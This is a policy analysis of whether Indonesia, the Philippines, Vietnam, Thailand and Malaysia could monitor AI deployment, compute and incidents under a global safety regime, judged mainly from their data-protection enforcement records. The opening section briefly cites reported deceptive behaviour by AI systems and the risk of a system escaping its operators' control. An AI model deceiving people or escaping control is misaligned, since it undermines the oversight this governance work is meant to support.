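# Regulatory enforcement in Southeast Asia and its limits on global AI governance

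## What a global AI safety regime would ask of five Southeast Asian states

Global AI governance consists of the treaties, institutions and voluntary standards that governments use to try to manage cross-border risks from artificial intelligence. Most of it is new, and very little of it is binding. The risks range from fraud and faulty medical software to a very capable system helping someone build a weapon or escaping its operators' control. In July 2026, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he added that science cannot currently rule out catastrophic harm as capabilities increase.

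An AI safety regime is a set of international rules meant to prevent the gravest harms from AI, with a way to check that states and companies comply. The rules would have to work in countries that build none of the most advanced systems, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines. People in Jakarta and Manila use models that companies trained in California or Hangzhou, and data centres in Malaysia run American-designed chips for customers in third countries. Under such a regime, these five governments would need to know what is happening on their own territory and be able to do something about it.

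### Three monitoring duties

Under an international regime, a monitoring duty requires a state to watch something on its territory and report what it finds. For AI, the obvious things to watch are deployment, compute and incidents.

Deployment means making an AI system available for use in a country, whether the provider is a foreign company or a local institution. Suppose an international rule barred companies from offering any model that had failed an agreed test of whether it helps users make biological weapons. Indonesia would have to find out whether anyone was still offering such a model there. Even if the developer had withdrawn it, a local reseller might still be selling access through its own app. The regulator would have to notice the app, identify the model behind it, and get the reseller to stop. If the model's files were free to download, a local firm could run it on its own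 servers, and no foreign provider would have a record of its use.

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI systems. Chips are physical objects, and few companies make the best ones, so compute looks like the easiest of the three to count. For a data centre with 10,000 AI chips in the Malaysian state of Johor, Malaysia would have to record how many chips are there, who owns them and which company uses them, and to report it if a few hundred leave the building. The operator can easily count its own racks, but it may know much less about a customer who rents them through two intermediaries.

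An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. For example, if a hospital in Cebu found that its dosing software had recommended too much of a drug for several patients, it would tell the Philippine authority. The authority would tell an international body, which would warn every other country whose hospitals run the same software. This process depends on someone reporting the error, and the hospital and its supplier both have reasons to keep quiet. The closest duty that companies in the region already know is breach notification, which requires them to tell the authorities when personal data has leaked.

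### Why the work falls to national authorities

An international body without its own inspectors cannot learn any of this directly, because it has no right to enter a building in Johor or demand a reseller's records in Jakarta. Ordinarily, only the host state, meaning the state where an AI system is used or a data centre stands, can compel anyone there to allow entry or hand over records. The information therefore has to pass from the company to the national authority and then to the international body, which sees only what the authority reports.

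If a state reports no AI incidents for a year, observers abroad cannot tell whether there were none. Hospitals and banks might have had dozens and told nobody, or they might have reported them to an authority with only two officials to read the reports. A state outside the regime would at least be visibly missing from the data, whereas a report of zero incidents from a member with a weak authority could be falsely reassuring.

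Inspectors would help less than one might expect because they need to know which buildings to visit. Under nuclear safeguards, the best-known inspection system, they start from the host state's own declarations.

A safety regime needs host states because some of the information it requires exists only locally. Chip makers know whom they sold to, and AI developers and cloud companies can see their own accounts in every country. It seems the governments with authority over those firms, chiefly the American and the Chinese, could collect that information directly from them, probably more cheaply than host states could. But a seller's records stop at the first buyer and a developer's at the registered customer. They don't cover chips that the buyer passes on, models running from downloaded copies, or the Cebu patients if the hospital never contacts its supplier.

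### The international bodies and agreements of late 2026

No worldwide treaty yet imposes any of the three duties for AI. The current arrangements are a network of testing institutes, two United Nations processes, a European-led convention that is not yet in force, and voluntary regional guidance.

The testing institutes are government bodies that evaluate advanced AI models, and they formed an international network in 2024. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that in December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Britain's own institute, the AI Security Institute (2026), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom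 and the United States. None of the five states belongs. The network works on methods for measuring what models can do, and its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare them. This work is useful to a regulator that has a model to test and knows how to test it, but it does not help anyone find out which models people are using in Thailand.

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess existing research on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do about it. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms by a vote of 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". That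 objection matters for any regime that would need American chip makers and developers to cooperate.

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, is its only member from the five states. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists nobody from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Vietnam. Members serve in a personal capacity, so she does not represent the Philippine government.

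All five states can take part in the Dialogue, which is open to every UN member. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Before then, its new co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The first co-chairs reported that governments still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Reporting duties for host states are therefore some way off.

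The only binding text is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of European states, separate from the European Union, though it lets outsiders such as Japan and Uruguay sign. By its second anniversary the convention had 21 signatures and, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then a wait of about three months. Alain Berset, the Council's Secretary General, explains that countries from all over the world can join only after that. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no Southeast Asian state as a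 signatory.

Joining the convention would not impose the three duties in any case. A party must report periodically to the other parties on the steps it has taken to apply the convention, but these reports cover its own laws and policies, not chips or incidents. The convention also gives each party some choice in how it addresses private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them in full, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". That choice would matter greatly for states whose AI comes mostly from foreign companies.

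The fourth piece is the only one in which all five states take part. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued a voluntary guide on AI governance and ethics in 2024 and extended it to generative AI in 2025, also on a voluntary basis. Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) note in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* that this leaves room for uneven capacities but results in different levels of protection from one country to the next. In October 2025, ASEAN's leaders also agreed to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Malaysia had promoted during its year as chair, to help member governments cooperate.

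The law scholar Han-Wei Liu views the voluntary approach more favourably. In an abstract reproduced in Solum's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026), Liu argues that the guides set a shared floor, broadly in line with OECD and UNESCO principles, on which each state can build the system that suits it. That is a fair defence of the guides as guidance, but it leaves a problem for monitoring, because reports from states that classify AI systems differently cannot be combined. Liu recognises the difficulty and names making the national systems work together as the region's next challenge. ASEAN members are also choosing different outside partners on AI and supply chains. In November 2026, Malaysia was urging ASEAN to develop governance frameworks and safeguards together with China, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*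 (2026).

### Proposals for a binding agreement

Singapore has made the most prominent recent proposal from within the region. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that countries need common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new international institution to manage AI risks, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Researchers had already described in more detail what states themselves would have to do.

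*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of firms or individual AI projects. To be certified, a state would have to show the organisation that its oversight of AI met the international standard. Other states would enforce the scheme by banning imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could also refuse to export AI chips to those jurisdictions. Weak regulation could therefore hurt a state's economy. If Malaysia failed certification, for example, its data centres could lose their supply of chips.

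The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has proposed a stricter plan. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban very large training runs and require parties to report smaller ones. Parties would also have to ensure that any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip from 2022, was in a facility declared to an international body and open to its monitoring. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers, so the host state would have to look for equipment that could be in a university basement or a rented office, as well as for large data centres.

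No government has adopted either plan, but they are still the best available guide to how much work a global regime would require of states. The 2023 proposal relies on the national regulator to check compliance and has it graded, while the 2025 draft brings in international monitors but requires the state to locate the chips for them first.

### The five states

The five states have about 607 million people, some 87% of Southeast Asia's population, based on figures in Worldometer's *South-Eastern Asia Population*. A safety regime that could not monitor how AI is used there would miss a large share of the world's users. The region's share of the world's data centres is also growing fast, led by Malaysia, so these states matter for tracking chips as well.

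| State | Population (millions) | World Bank income group, and years in it | Main digital regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 283.5 | Upper-middle, 6 years | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs |
| Philippines | 115.8 | Upper-middle, since July 2026 | Department of Information and Communications Technology; National Privacy Commission for personal data |
| Vietnam | 101.0 | Upper-middle, since July 2026 | Ministry of Science and Technology for AI; Ministry of Public Security for personal data |
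| Thailand | 71.7 | Upper-middle, 15 years | Ministry of Digital Economy and Society |
| Malaysia | 35.6 | Upper-middle, 37 years | Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission |

All five states still count as middle-income. The World Bank classifies countries each July by the previous year's gross national income per head, and its middle-income band runs from $1,176 to $14,375, a twelvefold range. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) puts the line between lower-middle and upper-middle income at $4,636. Vietnam and the Philippines crossed that line in the July 2026 update, which the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) attributes to exports in Vietnam and to broad growth across industries in the Philippines. Both crossed it narrowly. Ang's *The World Bank has elevated Vietnam and the Philippines to upper-middle-income status* (2026) gives $4,970 a head for Vietnam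 and $4,850 for the Philippines, and is also the source for the other three countries' years in the table.

The classification is a poor guide to how well a state can regulate, but it can affect funding because it helps decide which countries get concessional loans and development assistance. Vietnam and the Philippines may find it harder to get outside funds for building up a regulator just as new digital duties arrive.

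Whether the bodies in the table's last column could carry out the three monitoring duties depends on enforcement capacity, meaning a state's ability to detect breaches of a rule, act on them and get the offender to change its behaviour. Willingness is a separate matter, since a government may have the staff and powers to act against a company but prefer not to, for instance because it wants the company's investment. AI law offers little evidence on either point so far. Only Vietnam among the five has a comprehensive AI statute, and Liu warns that passing one is not a reliable measure of governance capacity. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from laws these governments have had longer to enforce, above all those on personal data and online platforms.

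## How to judge whether a state can enforce a digital law

Laws on personal data and online platforms leave a long record of statutes, start dates, speeches, inspections and fines, but much of it is a poor guide to whether companies obey. In *Looking Like a State* (2013), Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews tried to explain why some governments fail for decades at basic administrative tasks. They used the term "isomorphic mimicry" for states that copy the outward forms of well-run ones, such as the agency, the law and the organisation chart, without being able to do the work. Mimicry can benefit a state because donors and investors see the forms but rarely the work. An AI treaty that rewarded its members for passing a law and naming a regulator would tempt them to do the same.

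In *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished a ruler's freedom to make decisions without consulting anyone from the state's ability to carry out those decisions across its territory, which he called infrastructural power. A government may be free to issue any decree and still have nobody to check whether a reseller in a provincial town is following it.

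### Seven stages from statute to behaviour

An assessor can avoid the problem by tracing one rule at a time from the statute book to the companies it covers, and crediting the state only with the stages for which there is evidence.

| Stage | Evidence to look for | Usual false signal |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | A text with a duty, a penalty and a named enforcer | A high maximum fine |
| In force | A start date in the past, and the detailed rules the duty depends on | A start date followed by an unofficial grace period |
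| Regulator working | Members and staff in post, a budget, decisions on real cases | A launch event or a cooperation agreement |
| Breaches detected | Breaches the regulator found for itself; complaints it has actually examined | Inspection totals |
| Penalty imposed | A dated order that states the breach and the amount | A press conference announcing an investigation |
| Penalty paid or order obeyed | A receipt, a court seizure, a follow-up check | The sum of all fines announced |
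| Behaviour changed | The same test of companies, repeated over several years | Training numbers, self-assessment scores |

Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) shows how long it can take to get from passing a law to penalizing violations. The Act dates from 2019 but took full effect only on 1 June 2022, according to Deloitte's *Notifications and rules issued under the PDPA* (2022). Enforcement then stayed relaxed for more than a year. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Signals End to Relaxation of PDPA Enforcement* (2023) dates the change to 18 October 2023, when the Thai data protection authority published its first decision imposing administrative measures on a company. The first fine followed in 2024, five years after the Act was passed, so the existence of a law is weak evidence that a state enforces it. The size of the maximum fine would also have been a poor guide. The Act allows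 up to 5 million baht (about $150,000) per contravention, according to OneAsia's *PDPA Enforcement Intensifies*, and this maximum already applied in 2022 and 2023, when the authority fined nobody.

Dividing an inspection total by the number of working days it covers gives a sense of how thorough the checks could have been. In June 2026 the Thai authority's secretary-general said that it had checked the readiness of more than 590,000 organisations and given them recommendations, as reported in Thairath's *Online Crime Losses in Thailand Soar to 7.48 Billion Baht* (2026). Over four years of about 250 working days each, that comes to 590 organisations a day. Nobody can examine a hospital's records system at that speed, so the total probably consists mostly of automated checks or standard letters. These may do some good, but they would not show an international body whether Thailand can inspect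 a data centre. The authority also has a software crawler that monitors web addresses for data breaches around the clock. To judge its value for enforcement, an international body would need to know how many unreported leaks the crawler found and what the authority did about them.

An announced fine is an order to pay, which a company might ignore. PDPA Thailand's *Section 90* explains that the expert committee that decides cases under the Thai Act can then use the state's general procedure for executing administrative orders. If that fails, the committee can sue in the Administrative Court, which can have the company's assets seized and auctioned. Orders that involve no money need checking too. The law firm LawPlus notes that the first fine came with instructions to appoint a data protection officer, improve security and train staff. Only a return visit or documents from the company would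 show whether it complied.

Changed behaviour is the hardest thing to observe, partly because the available numbers are ambiguous. Companies reported 175 breaches to the Thai authority between October 2022 and June 2023, and 355 in the same nine months a year later. Sangnak, in *Update from PDPC Thailand*, takes this rise as a sign that organisations are ill-prepared, and a rise in complaints over roughly the same period as a healthy growth in public awareness. But more breach reports could also mean that companies have become more honest, and more complaints could mean that they treat people's data worse. The authority's new Privacy Index has a different weakness, since it draws partly on surveys and on scores from a readiness model. It would be better to run the same experiment every year, for instance by asking a hundred companies to disclose what data they hold on a customer and counting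 how many answer properly.

### Four reasons why nothing happens

Suppose a foreign company's chatbot leaks its users' conversations, and a year later the national regulator has done nothing. The regulator may have too few staff, or none who can trace the leak. The law may give it no power over this kind of breach. The government may prefer to leave the company alone. Or the company may have nothing in the country that the regulator could seize or shut down.

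A state may fail to enforce a digital law for four reasons that look the same from abroad but need different remedies. More money and training would help a regulator that lacks staff but would be wasted on one whose minister doesn't want the case opened. If the regulator lacks the necessary powers, the law has to be amended. If the company is out of reach, the regulator needs help from the state where the company is based.

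To tell the causes apart, one can compare cases that differ in a single respect:

1. Read the law. Does it cover this conduct, reach companies abroad, and let the regulator demand documents and impose a penalty? If not, the missing power is enough to explain the silence, whatever else may also be wrong.
2. Compare a foreign company with a local one that broke the same rule in the same way. If the regulator acts only against the local one, it probably has no hold over the foreign one. To confirm this, look for an office, a bank account, a licence or local advertisers. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that governments control foreign internet companies mainly through such local assets and intermediaries.
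3. Compare simple cases with difficult ones against companies of similar standing. Proving that a website has no privacy notice takes minutes, while tracing a leak through three suppliers takes a forensic specialist. If the simple cases get finished and the difficult ones pile up, the regulator lacks staff or skills.
4. Compare cases of equal difficulty with different political costs. If an ordinary shop gets a fine and a ministry, a large investor or a minister's relative gets a reminder, the obstacle is political will.

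A sudden rise in enforcement can also be a clue that a state had lacked political will rather than staff. *Forbearance* (2016), by the political scientist Alisha Holland, examines why Latin American politicians leave laws against street vending and squatting unenforced, and defines forbearance as non-enforcement that is intentional and revocable. If the same officials on the same budget close twenty cases in the month after a scandal, then staffing was not what held them back before. The inference fails if the government borrowed police and prosecutors to close those cases, because it may not be able to keep them.

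Political will and staffing are also hard to separate when a government weakens a regulator by underfunding it. Thirty vacancies at a regulator reflect the government's priorities if it also pays for a well-staffed unit to remove online content it dislikes. The comparison should therefore include the budgets of related agencies in the same government. Most regulators in the region have only a handful of cases, too few to make any of these comparisons conclusive.

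### The same numbers from a weak regulator and a selective one

Thailand has enough data for a worked example. By 1 August 2025, the country's privacy regulator had issued nine fine orders in six cases, worth more than 21.5 million baht ($654,000) in total, according to MLex's *Thai privacy regulator steps up enforcement with fines in five cases* (2025). At a public event in January 2026, the regulator's office put the number of complaints at 2,672, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Key Takeaways from Thailand’s Data Privacy Day 2026* (2026).

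The sanction rate is the number of cases ending in a penalty divided by the number of complaints over the same period:

6 ÷ 2,672 = 0.0022, or about 0.2%

That is one case in every 445 complaints. Counting the nine orders instead of the six cases gives 0.34%.

For the mean fine, the exact amounts are available. The eight fines of 2025, as listed in Tilleke & Gibbins' *More Than a Warning* (2025), add up to 14,533,180 baht, and the 2024 fine was 7 million:

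21,533,180 ÷ 9 = about 2.39 million baht, or some $73,000

The median fine is 1.21 million baht, half the mean. The fines range from 16,940 baht, for an individual contractor, to 7 million, and the two fines of 7 million make up 65% of the total, so the mean mostly reflects those two companies. Across all 2,672 complaints, the fines average about 8,000 baht ($245) per complaint. That is very little for a company deciding whether to pay for a security audit, if its risk is average.

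The count of fines stops five months before the count of complaints. This probably matters little, because in June 2026 the authority still gave its total fines as just over 21.5 million baht. A larger uncertainty is when the complaint count began. Sangnak gives 204 complaints for the year to September 2023 and 616 for the following year. If the 2,672 include those 820, the remaining 1,850 or so must have arrived mostly in the next sixteen months, at more than twice the earlier monthly pace. That is plausible, as complaints had already tripled once. If the 2,672 came on top of the 820, the rate falls to 0.17%, but it rounds to 0.2% either way. The government's open data portal has an entry for these complaints, PDPC's *จำนวนการร้องเรียนจากเจ้าของข้อมูลส่วนบุคคล* (2025), but it was last maintained in May 2025, too early to settle the question.

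Dividing by reported breaches gives a higher figure. The six cases would be 1.1% of the 530 reports in the two nine-month periods that Sangnak covers. The true rate must be lower, because those periods cover less than half the time since the Act took full effect.

France's data protection authority, one of the most active in Europe, provides a comparison for the 0.2% figure. It received 17,772 complaints in 2024 and imposed 87 penalties, or 0.49%, according to GRC Report's *CNIL’s 2024 Report*. At the French rate, Thailand's 2,672 complaints would have led to 13 penalties, compared with the nine orders it issued. A difference of four penalties over several years is too little to call one regulator strong and the other weak. The gap may be wider for milder measures. France took 331 corrective measures of all kinds in 2024, or 1.9% of complaints. Latvia, a much smaller country, took 26 and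 reviewed 912 complaints, a rate of just under 3%, according to Data State Inspectorate's *2024 in Numbers*. The Thai authority's June 2026 statement included totals for fines and organisations advised, but none for corrective orders.

Two invented regulators show why that missing number matters. Both receive 2,672 complaints and issue the same nine fines in the same six cases:

| What happened to the complaints | Selective regulator | Weak regulator |
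|---|---|---|
| Dismissed after examination | 900 | 120 |
| Company corrected the problem | 1,500 | 40 |
| Still waiting | 266 | 2,506 |
| Ended in a fine | 6 | 6 |

A selective regulator and a weak one could both report a sanction rate of 0.2% and a mean fine of 2.39 million baht, even if the selective one had dealt with nine in ten complaints and the weak one with about one in sixteen.

Thai law supports the selective reading. Section 90 lets the expert committee issue a warning or an order to correct the problem before any fine, and the 2022 rules that Deloitte summarises reserve fines for severe cases. ILCT's *The Personal Data Protection Committee issues notifications regarding enforcement of the PDPA* describes a policy for the early years of fining only serious or repeated violations. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended something similar in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In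 their enforcement pyramid, regulators mostly persuade and warn at the broad base, and move up to heavier penalties only when companies don't respond. A working pyramid would produce a low sanction rate. Some published Thai decisions come from the base. In one described in Nishimura & Asahi's *Thai Personal Data Protection Committee Actively Enforces The Personal Data Protection Laws* (2024), a bank corrected its consent form after a customer complained, and the authority closed the case without a penalty. The complaint counts as a failure in the sanction rate, even though the bank changed its behaviour.

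There is also evidence of weakness. The total for fines did not visibly change between August 2025 and June 2026, although complaints kept arriving. After the 2025 fines, the authority's office was reviewing "a large number of cases", according to the law firm Rajah & Tann, and a backlog is more consistent with a shortage of staff than with a policy of leniency. Most complaints allege that companies collect too much data or use it without a lawful basis, while most penalties are for weak security and unreported leaks. Leaks come to light without an investigation when scammers start calling customers, and proving them takes less legal argument than showing that a company had no lawful basis for its marketing list. A regulator could also reasonably treat leaks as the more severe cases.

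The stalled total is better evidence of weakness than the sanction rate, though it doesn't prove it. Of the four possible causes, missing legal power is not the explanation, because LawPlus points out that Section 72(2) lets the expert committee investigate even without a complaint. One of the 2025 fines went to a state agency, so the authority will at least sometimes act against the government, though that fine was only 153,120 baht. Its power over foreign companies remains untested, as none of the 2025 cases concerned a global platform. The remaining candidates are policy and staffing, and four more figures would do much to show which is responsible: complaints closed, the age of those still open, corrective orders checked for compliance, and fines collected.

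New cases can also help. In November 2026 the Thai authority pressed Thai Airways to find out how an unauthorised person had gained access to the booking data of 65,029 passengers, according to Post Today's *สคส. จี้การบินไทยสอบเหตุเข้าถึงข้อมูลจองตั๋ว 65,029 ราย* (2026). The airline had learned of the breach from Amadeus, its technology supplier, and reported it to the authority. The case is evidence of a working regulator, but not yet of one that can detect breaches itself. Publishing a finding and checking the repair would take the case two stages further, with or without a fine.

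### When a privacy record predicts an AI record

A state's record of enforcing privacy law is evidence of how well it can enforce AI law only to the extent that the two tasks are similar. That similarity depends on the agency, its tools, the companies it regulates, and the government's incentives in each case.

A Thai hospital that uses an AI system illustrates this. If the system exposes patients' files, the state's record of enforcing privacy law is an excellent guide, because the same authority would apply the same Act to the same hospital. If the system recommends a wrong dose and no data leaks, that record is nearly useless. Tilleke & Gibbins noted in January 2026 that the Act governs personal data within AI systems but does not regulate AI itself, and that Thailand's AI law was still a draft. The evidence would also differ, because an investigator can recognise a leaked file on sight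 but would need doctors and the supplier's technical records to show that software caused an overdose.

In Vietnam, personal data and AI fall under different ministries, so a different agency would enforce each law. Enforcing chip rules would differ from enforcing data protection law in almost every way. Customs and trade officials would have to look for hardware that its owner may have moved deliberately. Their government may also be competing to attract the data centres they would inspect, whereas fining a cosmetics company for a data leak doesn't put that investment at risk.

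Whether a poor enforcement record will repeat with AI also depends on its cause. A shortage of skilled staff carries over if the same agency gets the job, and probably gets worse, because AI cases are harder. Gaps in the privacy law don't carry over, since a new AI law can grant the missing powers. A lack of leverage over foreign companies carries over almost completely when the AI provider has no more presence in the country than the platforms did. Political will is the hardest to predict. A government indifferent to leaked phone numbers might act quickly against a model that helps people make weapons, particularly if other states made its chip supply conditional on enforcement, or it might protect an AI investor more firmly than it protected a local retailer.

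Failure at an easy enforcement task predicts a regulator's performance on harder ones better than success does. If a regulator misses stolen data on open sale, there is little reason to expect it to find a prohibited model on a private server. But finding the data would show only that it can search for things that sellers advertise.

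## Setting up the regulator

When each of the five states adopted its data protection rules, it had no regulator that could punish a company for breaking them. Four of them took at least three years to get one, and Indonesia still has none.

| State | Rules adopted | Regulator first able to seek or impose a penalty | Years between | Reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | May 2019 | June 2022 | 3.0 | Government postponed the start twice |
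| Vietnam | April 2023 | August 2026 | 3.3 | No scale of fines |
| Malaysia | June 2010 | November 2013 | 3.4 | Government had not brought the Act into force |
| Philippines | August 2012 | 2016 (referral for prosecution); August 2022 (its own fines) | about 3.6; 10 | No commission, then no schedule of fines |
| Indonesia | October 2022 | January 2027 at the earliest | at least 4.2 | No authority |

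The dates in the table are for the regulator, which would have to handle a careless company. Police and prosecutors could sometimes act sooner under criminal law.

The delays took different forms in the five countries. Thailand planned a one-year transition and extended it during the pandemic. Malaysia's Parliament passed the Personal Data Protection Act in 2010, but the Act came into force only on 15 November 2013, according to Linklaters (2026). The Philippines had a law from 2012 but nobody to apply it until the president appointed the first privacy commissioners in 2016. The commission's 2016 rules made fines depend on a schedule that it did not publish until 2022.

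Vietnam gave the work to an existing ministry, so it did not have to recruit a commission. It still needed more than three years, because no rule set the fine for each violation. A government that names an existing agency as its AI regulator would therefore save time on recruitment but would still need time to write the detailed rules. An AI treaty should probably allow three or four years between a state's adoption of the necessary law and its first case, which is a long time in a field where developers release new models every few months.

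### Indonesia's missing authority

Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law dates from 17 October 2022 and gave the government two years to prepare, during which it was supposed to create an authority that would answer directly to the president and impose administrative sanctions. On the day the two years ended, *Government moving at snail's pace in forming data protection body* (Loasana, 2024) reported that the government had not even issued the presidential regulation to establish the authority. Pratama Persadha of the cybersecurity research centre CISSReC called the government "half-hearted".

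The regulation has been passing between ministries ever since. An official described the process to parliament in early 2026, according to the state news agency Antara (2026). Officials drafted the regulation between 2022 and 2024 and sent it to the ministry responsible for administrative reform, which needed the president's approval to proceed and received it on 4 March 2025. Ministries discussed the draft until September, and the Ministry of Law then began reconciling it with other legislation. The government published the text at the end of February 2026, according to *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates* (2026) by the law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners.

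The draft regulation reached the president with a letter dated 20 May 2026, according to an account of court testimony in PPC Land's *Indonesia's data law faces court test* (2026). In July, the deputy minister for communication and digital affairs, Nezar Patria, said the regulation should be complete in about two months. On 4 November, Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026) reported that the draft was still in its final stage and awaiting the president, while the ministry prepared a task force for the handover. As far as public reports show, President Prabowo Subianto had not signed it by the start of December 2026.

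A staff shortage could explain slow drafting but not the last six months' delay, because a finished draft needs only a signature. The government also has the legal power, since the law orders it to create the authority. That leaves low priority or a dispute over who will control the new body. PPC Land attributes years of delay to the question of where the authority should sit, and officials have described its position inconsistently. Early in 2026 the ministry's secretary-general said the authority would report directly to the president. In July, Nezar said it would be independent but its reports would go to the president through the ministry, according to Antara's *Indonesia to set up independent personal data protection agency* (2026).

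In the meantime, the ministry's directorate general for digital space oversight supervises compliance. It checks the apps and websites of registered providers and monitors daily for illegal sales of personal data. It also takes reports from the public, so PPC Land overstates the problem when it writes that complaints have nowhere to go. But the law leaves administrative sanctions to the authority that has not yet been set up, so Indonesia can detect some breaches but has no regulator to fine the companies responsible. Courts had heard at least 23 criminal cases involving the law by March 2026, but the three that Assegaf Hamzah & Partners describe were against people who stole or misused data, not companies that failed to protect it.

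In April 2026, *Indonesian Constitutional Cases Challenge PDP Law* (Greenleaf and Rahman, 2026) reported that Indonesia's PDP Law still lacked implementing regulations and an authority, which it called "vital signs of life". On 16 July, the government enacted the regulations as Government Regulation 33 of 2026, which has 225 articles and confirms fines of up to 2% of annual revenue. Companies have six months to prepare, so sanctions become possible on 16 January 2027. However, the State Secretariat's website did not carry the text at first, and copies began to circulate among lawyers only in late August, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *PDP Law Updates* (2026). Companies therefore lost nearly a quarter of their preparation time before they could read the regulation.

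Some of the regulation will not work without the authority, even after January. Kurniawan (2026), in *Indonesia sets detailed data protection rules, but enforcement gaps remain*, singles out the procedures for sending data abroad and the rules on impact assessments, in which a company sets out the risks of a planned use of personal data and how it will reduce them. The official commentary on Regulation 33 lists AI among the new technologies that require an assessment, which gives Indonesia something close to a duty to document AI systems that process personal data. But the authority has to write the assessment method, and companies are meant to consult the authority about high-risk uses. Juwita (2026) reported in September, in *New data rules could unlock cross-border data flows*, that enforcement was still waiting for presidential approval of the authority.

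The government may also have settled one of the authority's first major decisions in advance. Regulation 33 lets the authority decide which countries protect personal data well enough for companies to send it there. In a trade agreement of 19 February 2026, Indonesia promised to recognise the United States as such a country. The agreement still needed ratification in March, and Assegaf Hamzah & Partners argue that it cannot replace the authority's own assessment. But if the authority judged American law inadequate, it would put the government in breach of a trade deal. Chip controls could put an AI regulator in a similar position, because governments often settle them in trade negotiations.

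### Vietnam's fines, three years late

Vietnam began with a decree, which the government can issue without the National Assembly. Decree 13 took effect on 1 July 2023 and required companies to obtain consent, assess risks and report breaches. Violators might face disciplinary, administrative or criminal penalties, but the decree did not set any amounts (Shivhare, Lee and Paulger 2025, *Making Sense of Vietnam's Latest Data Protection and Governance Regime*). A full law followed in June 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It capped ordinary fines at 3 billion dong (about $113,000), but under Vietnamese practice the government still had to issue a separate decree setting the fine for each violation.

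Vietnam's government issued Decree 330 on 19 August 2026, and it took effect the same day. It covers cybersecurity and personal data, and applies to foreign companies that provide online services and handle Vietnamese citizens' data. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree* (2026) lists maximum fines of 70 million dong (about $2,600) for processing data without valid consent, 80 million for failing to report a breach, and 100 million for failing to file an impact assessment. The maximum for failing to appoint a data protection officer is 30 million, one hundredth of the law's general cap.

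A large bank would hardly notice such amounts, but the orders that can accompany them are more serious. The ministry may stop a company from processing personal data until it has filed the missing assessment. If a company breaks the rules on sending data abroad, the ministry can suspend the transfers and fine it up to 5% of its previous year's revenue. Judging by the size of that penalty, the government seems to worry most about data leaving the country, since a company that lets criminals steal its customers' records risks a far smaller penalty than one that sends the same records to a server in Singapore without the required paperwork.

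Decree 330 took effect on 19 August 2026. Earlier violations are generally subject to the penalties in force when they occurred, unless the new ones are lighter. For most breaches of Decree 13, no scale of fines existed before that date. Tilleke & Gibbins expect active enforcement to begin now, and the decree's immediate start supports this. By early December the decree had been in force for three and a half months, too short a time to judge whether enforcement had become more active.

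### Whom the regulators answer to, and whom they can reach

An international body that relies on a national regulator needs to know whether the regulator can act against its own government. This depends on the regulator's place in the state and on which state bodies the law covers.

| State | Enforcer | Place in the state | Does the law cover the government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Personal Data Protection Commissioner | Government department under the digital minister | No, neither federal nor state |
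| Thailand | Committee with its own office | Digital ministry's top civil servant is vice-chair | Yes, except security work, parliament and courts |
| Vietnam | Ministry of Public Security | The police ministry itself | Yes, with wide exceptions for state functions |
| Philippines | National Privacy Commission | Independent commission attached to the ICT department | Yes, except data needed for official functions |
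| Indonesia | None yet; a ministry directorate supervises | Planned agency reporting through the ministry | Yes, except defence, law enforcement and some state administration |

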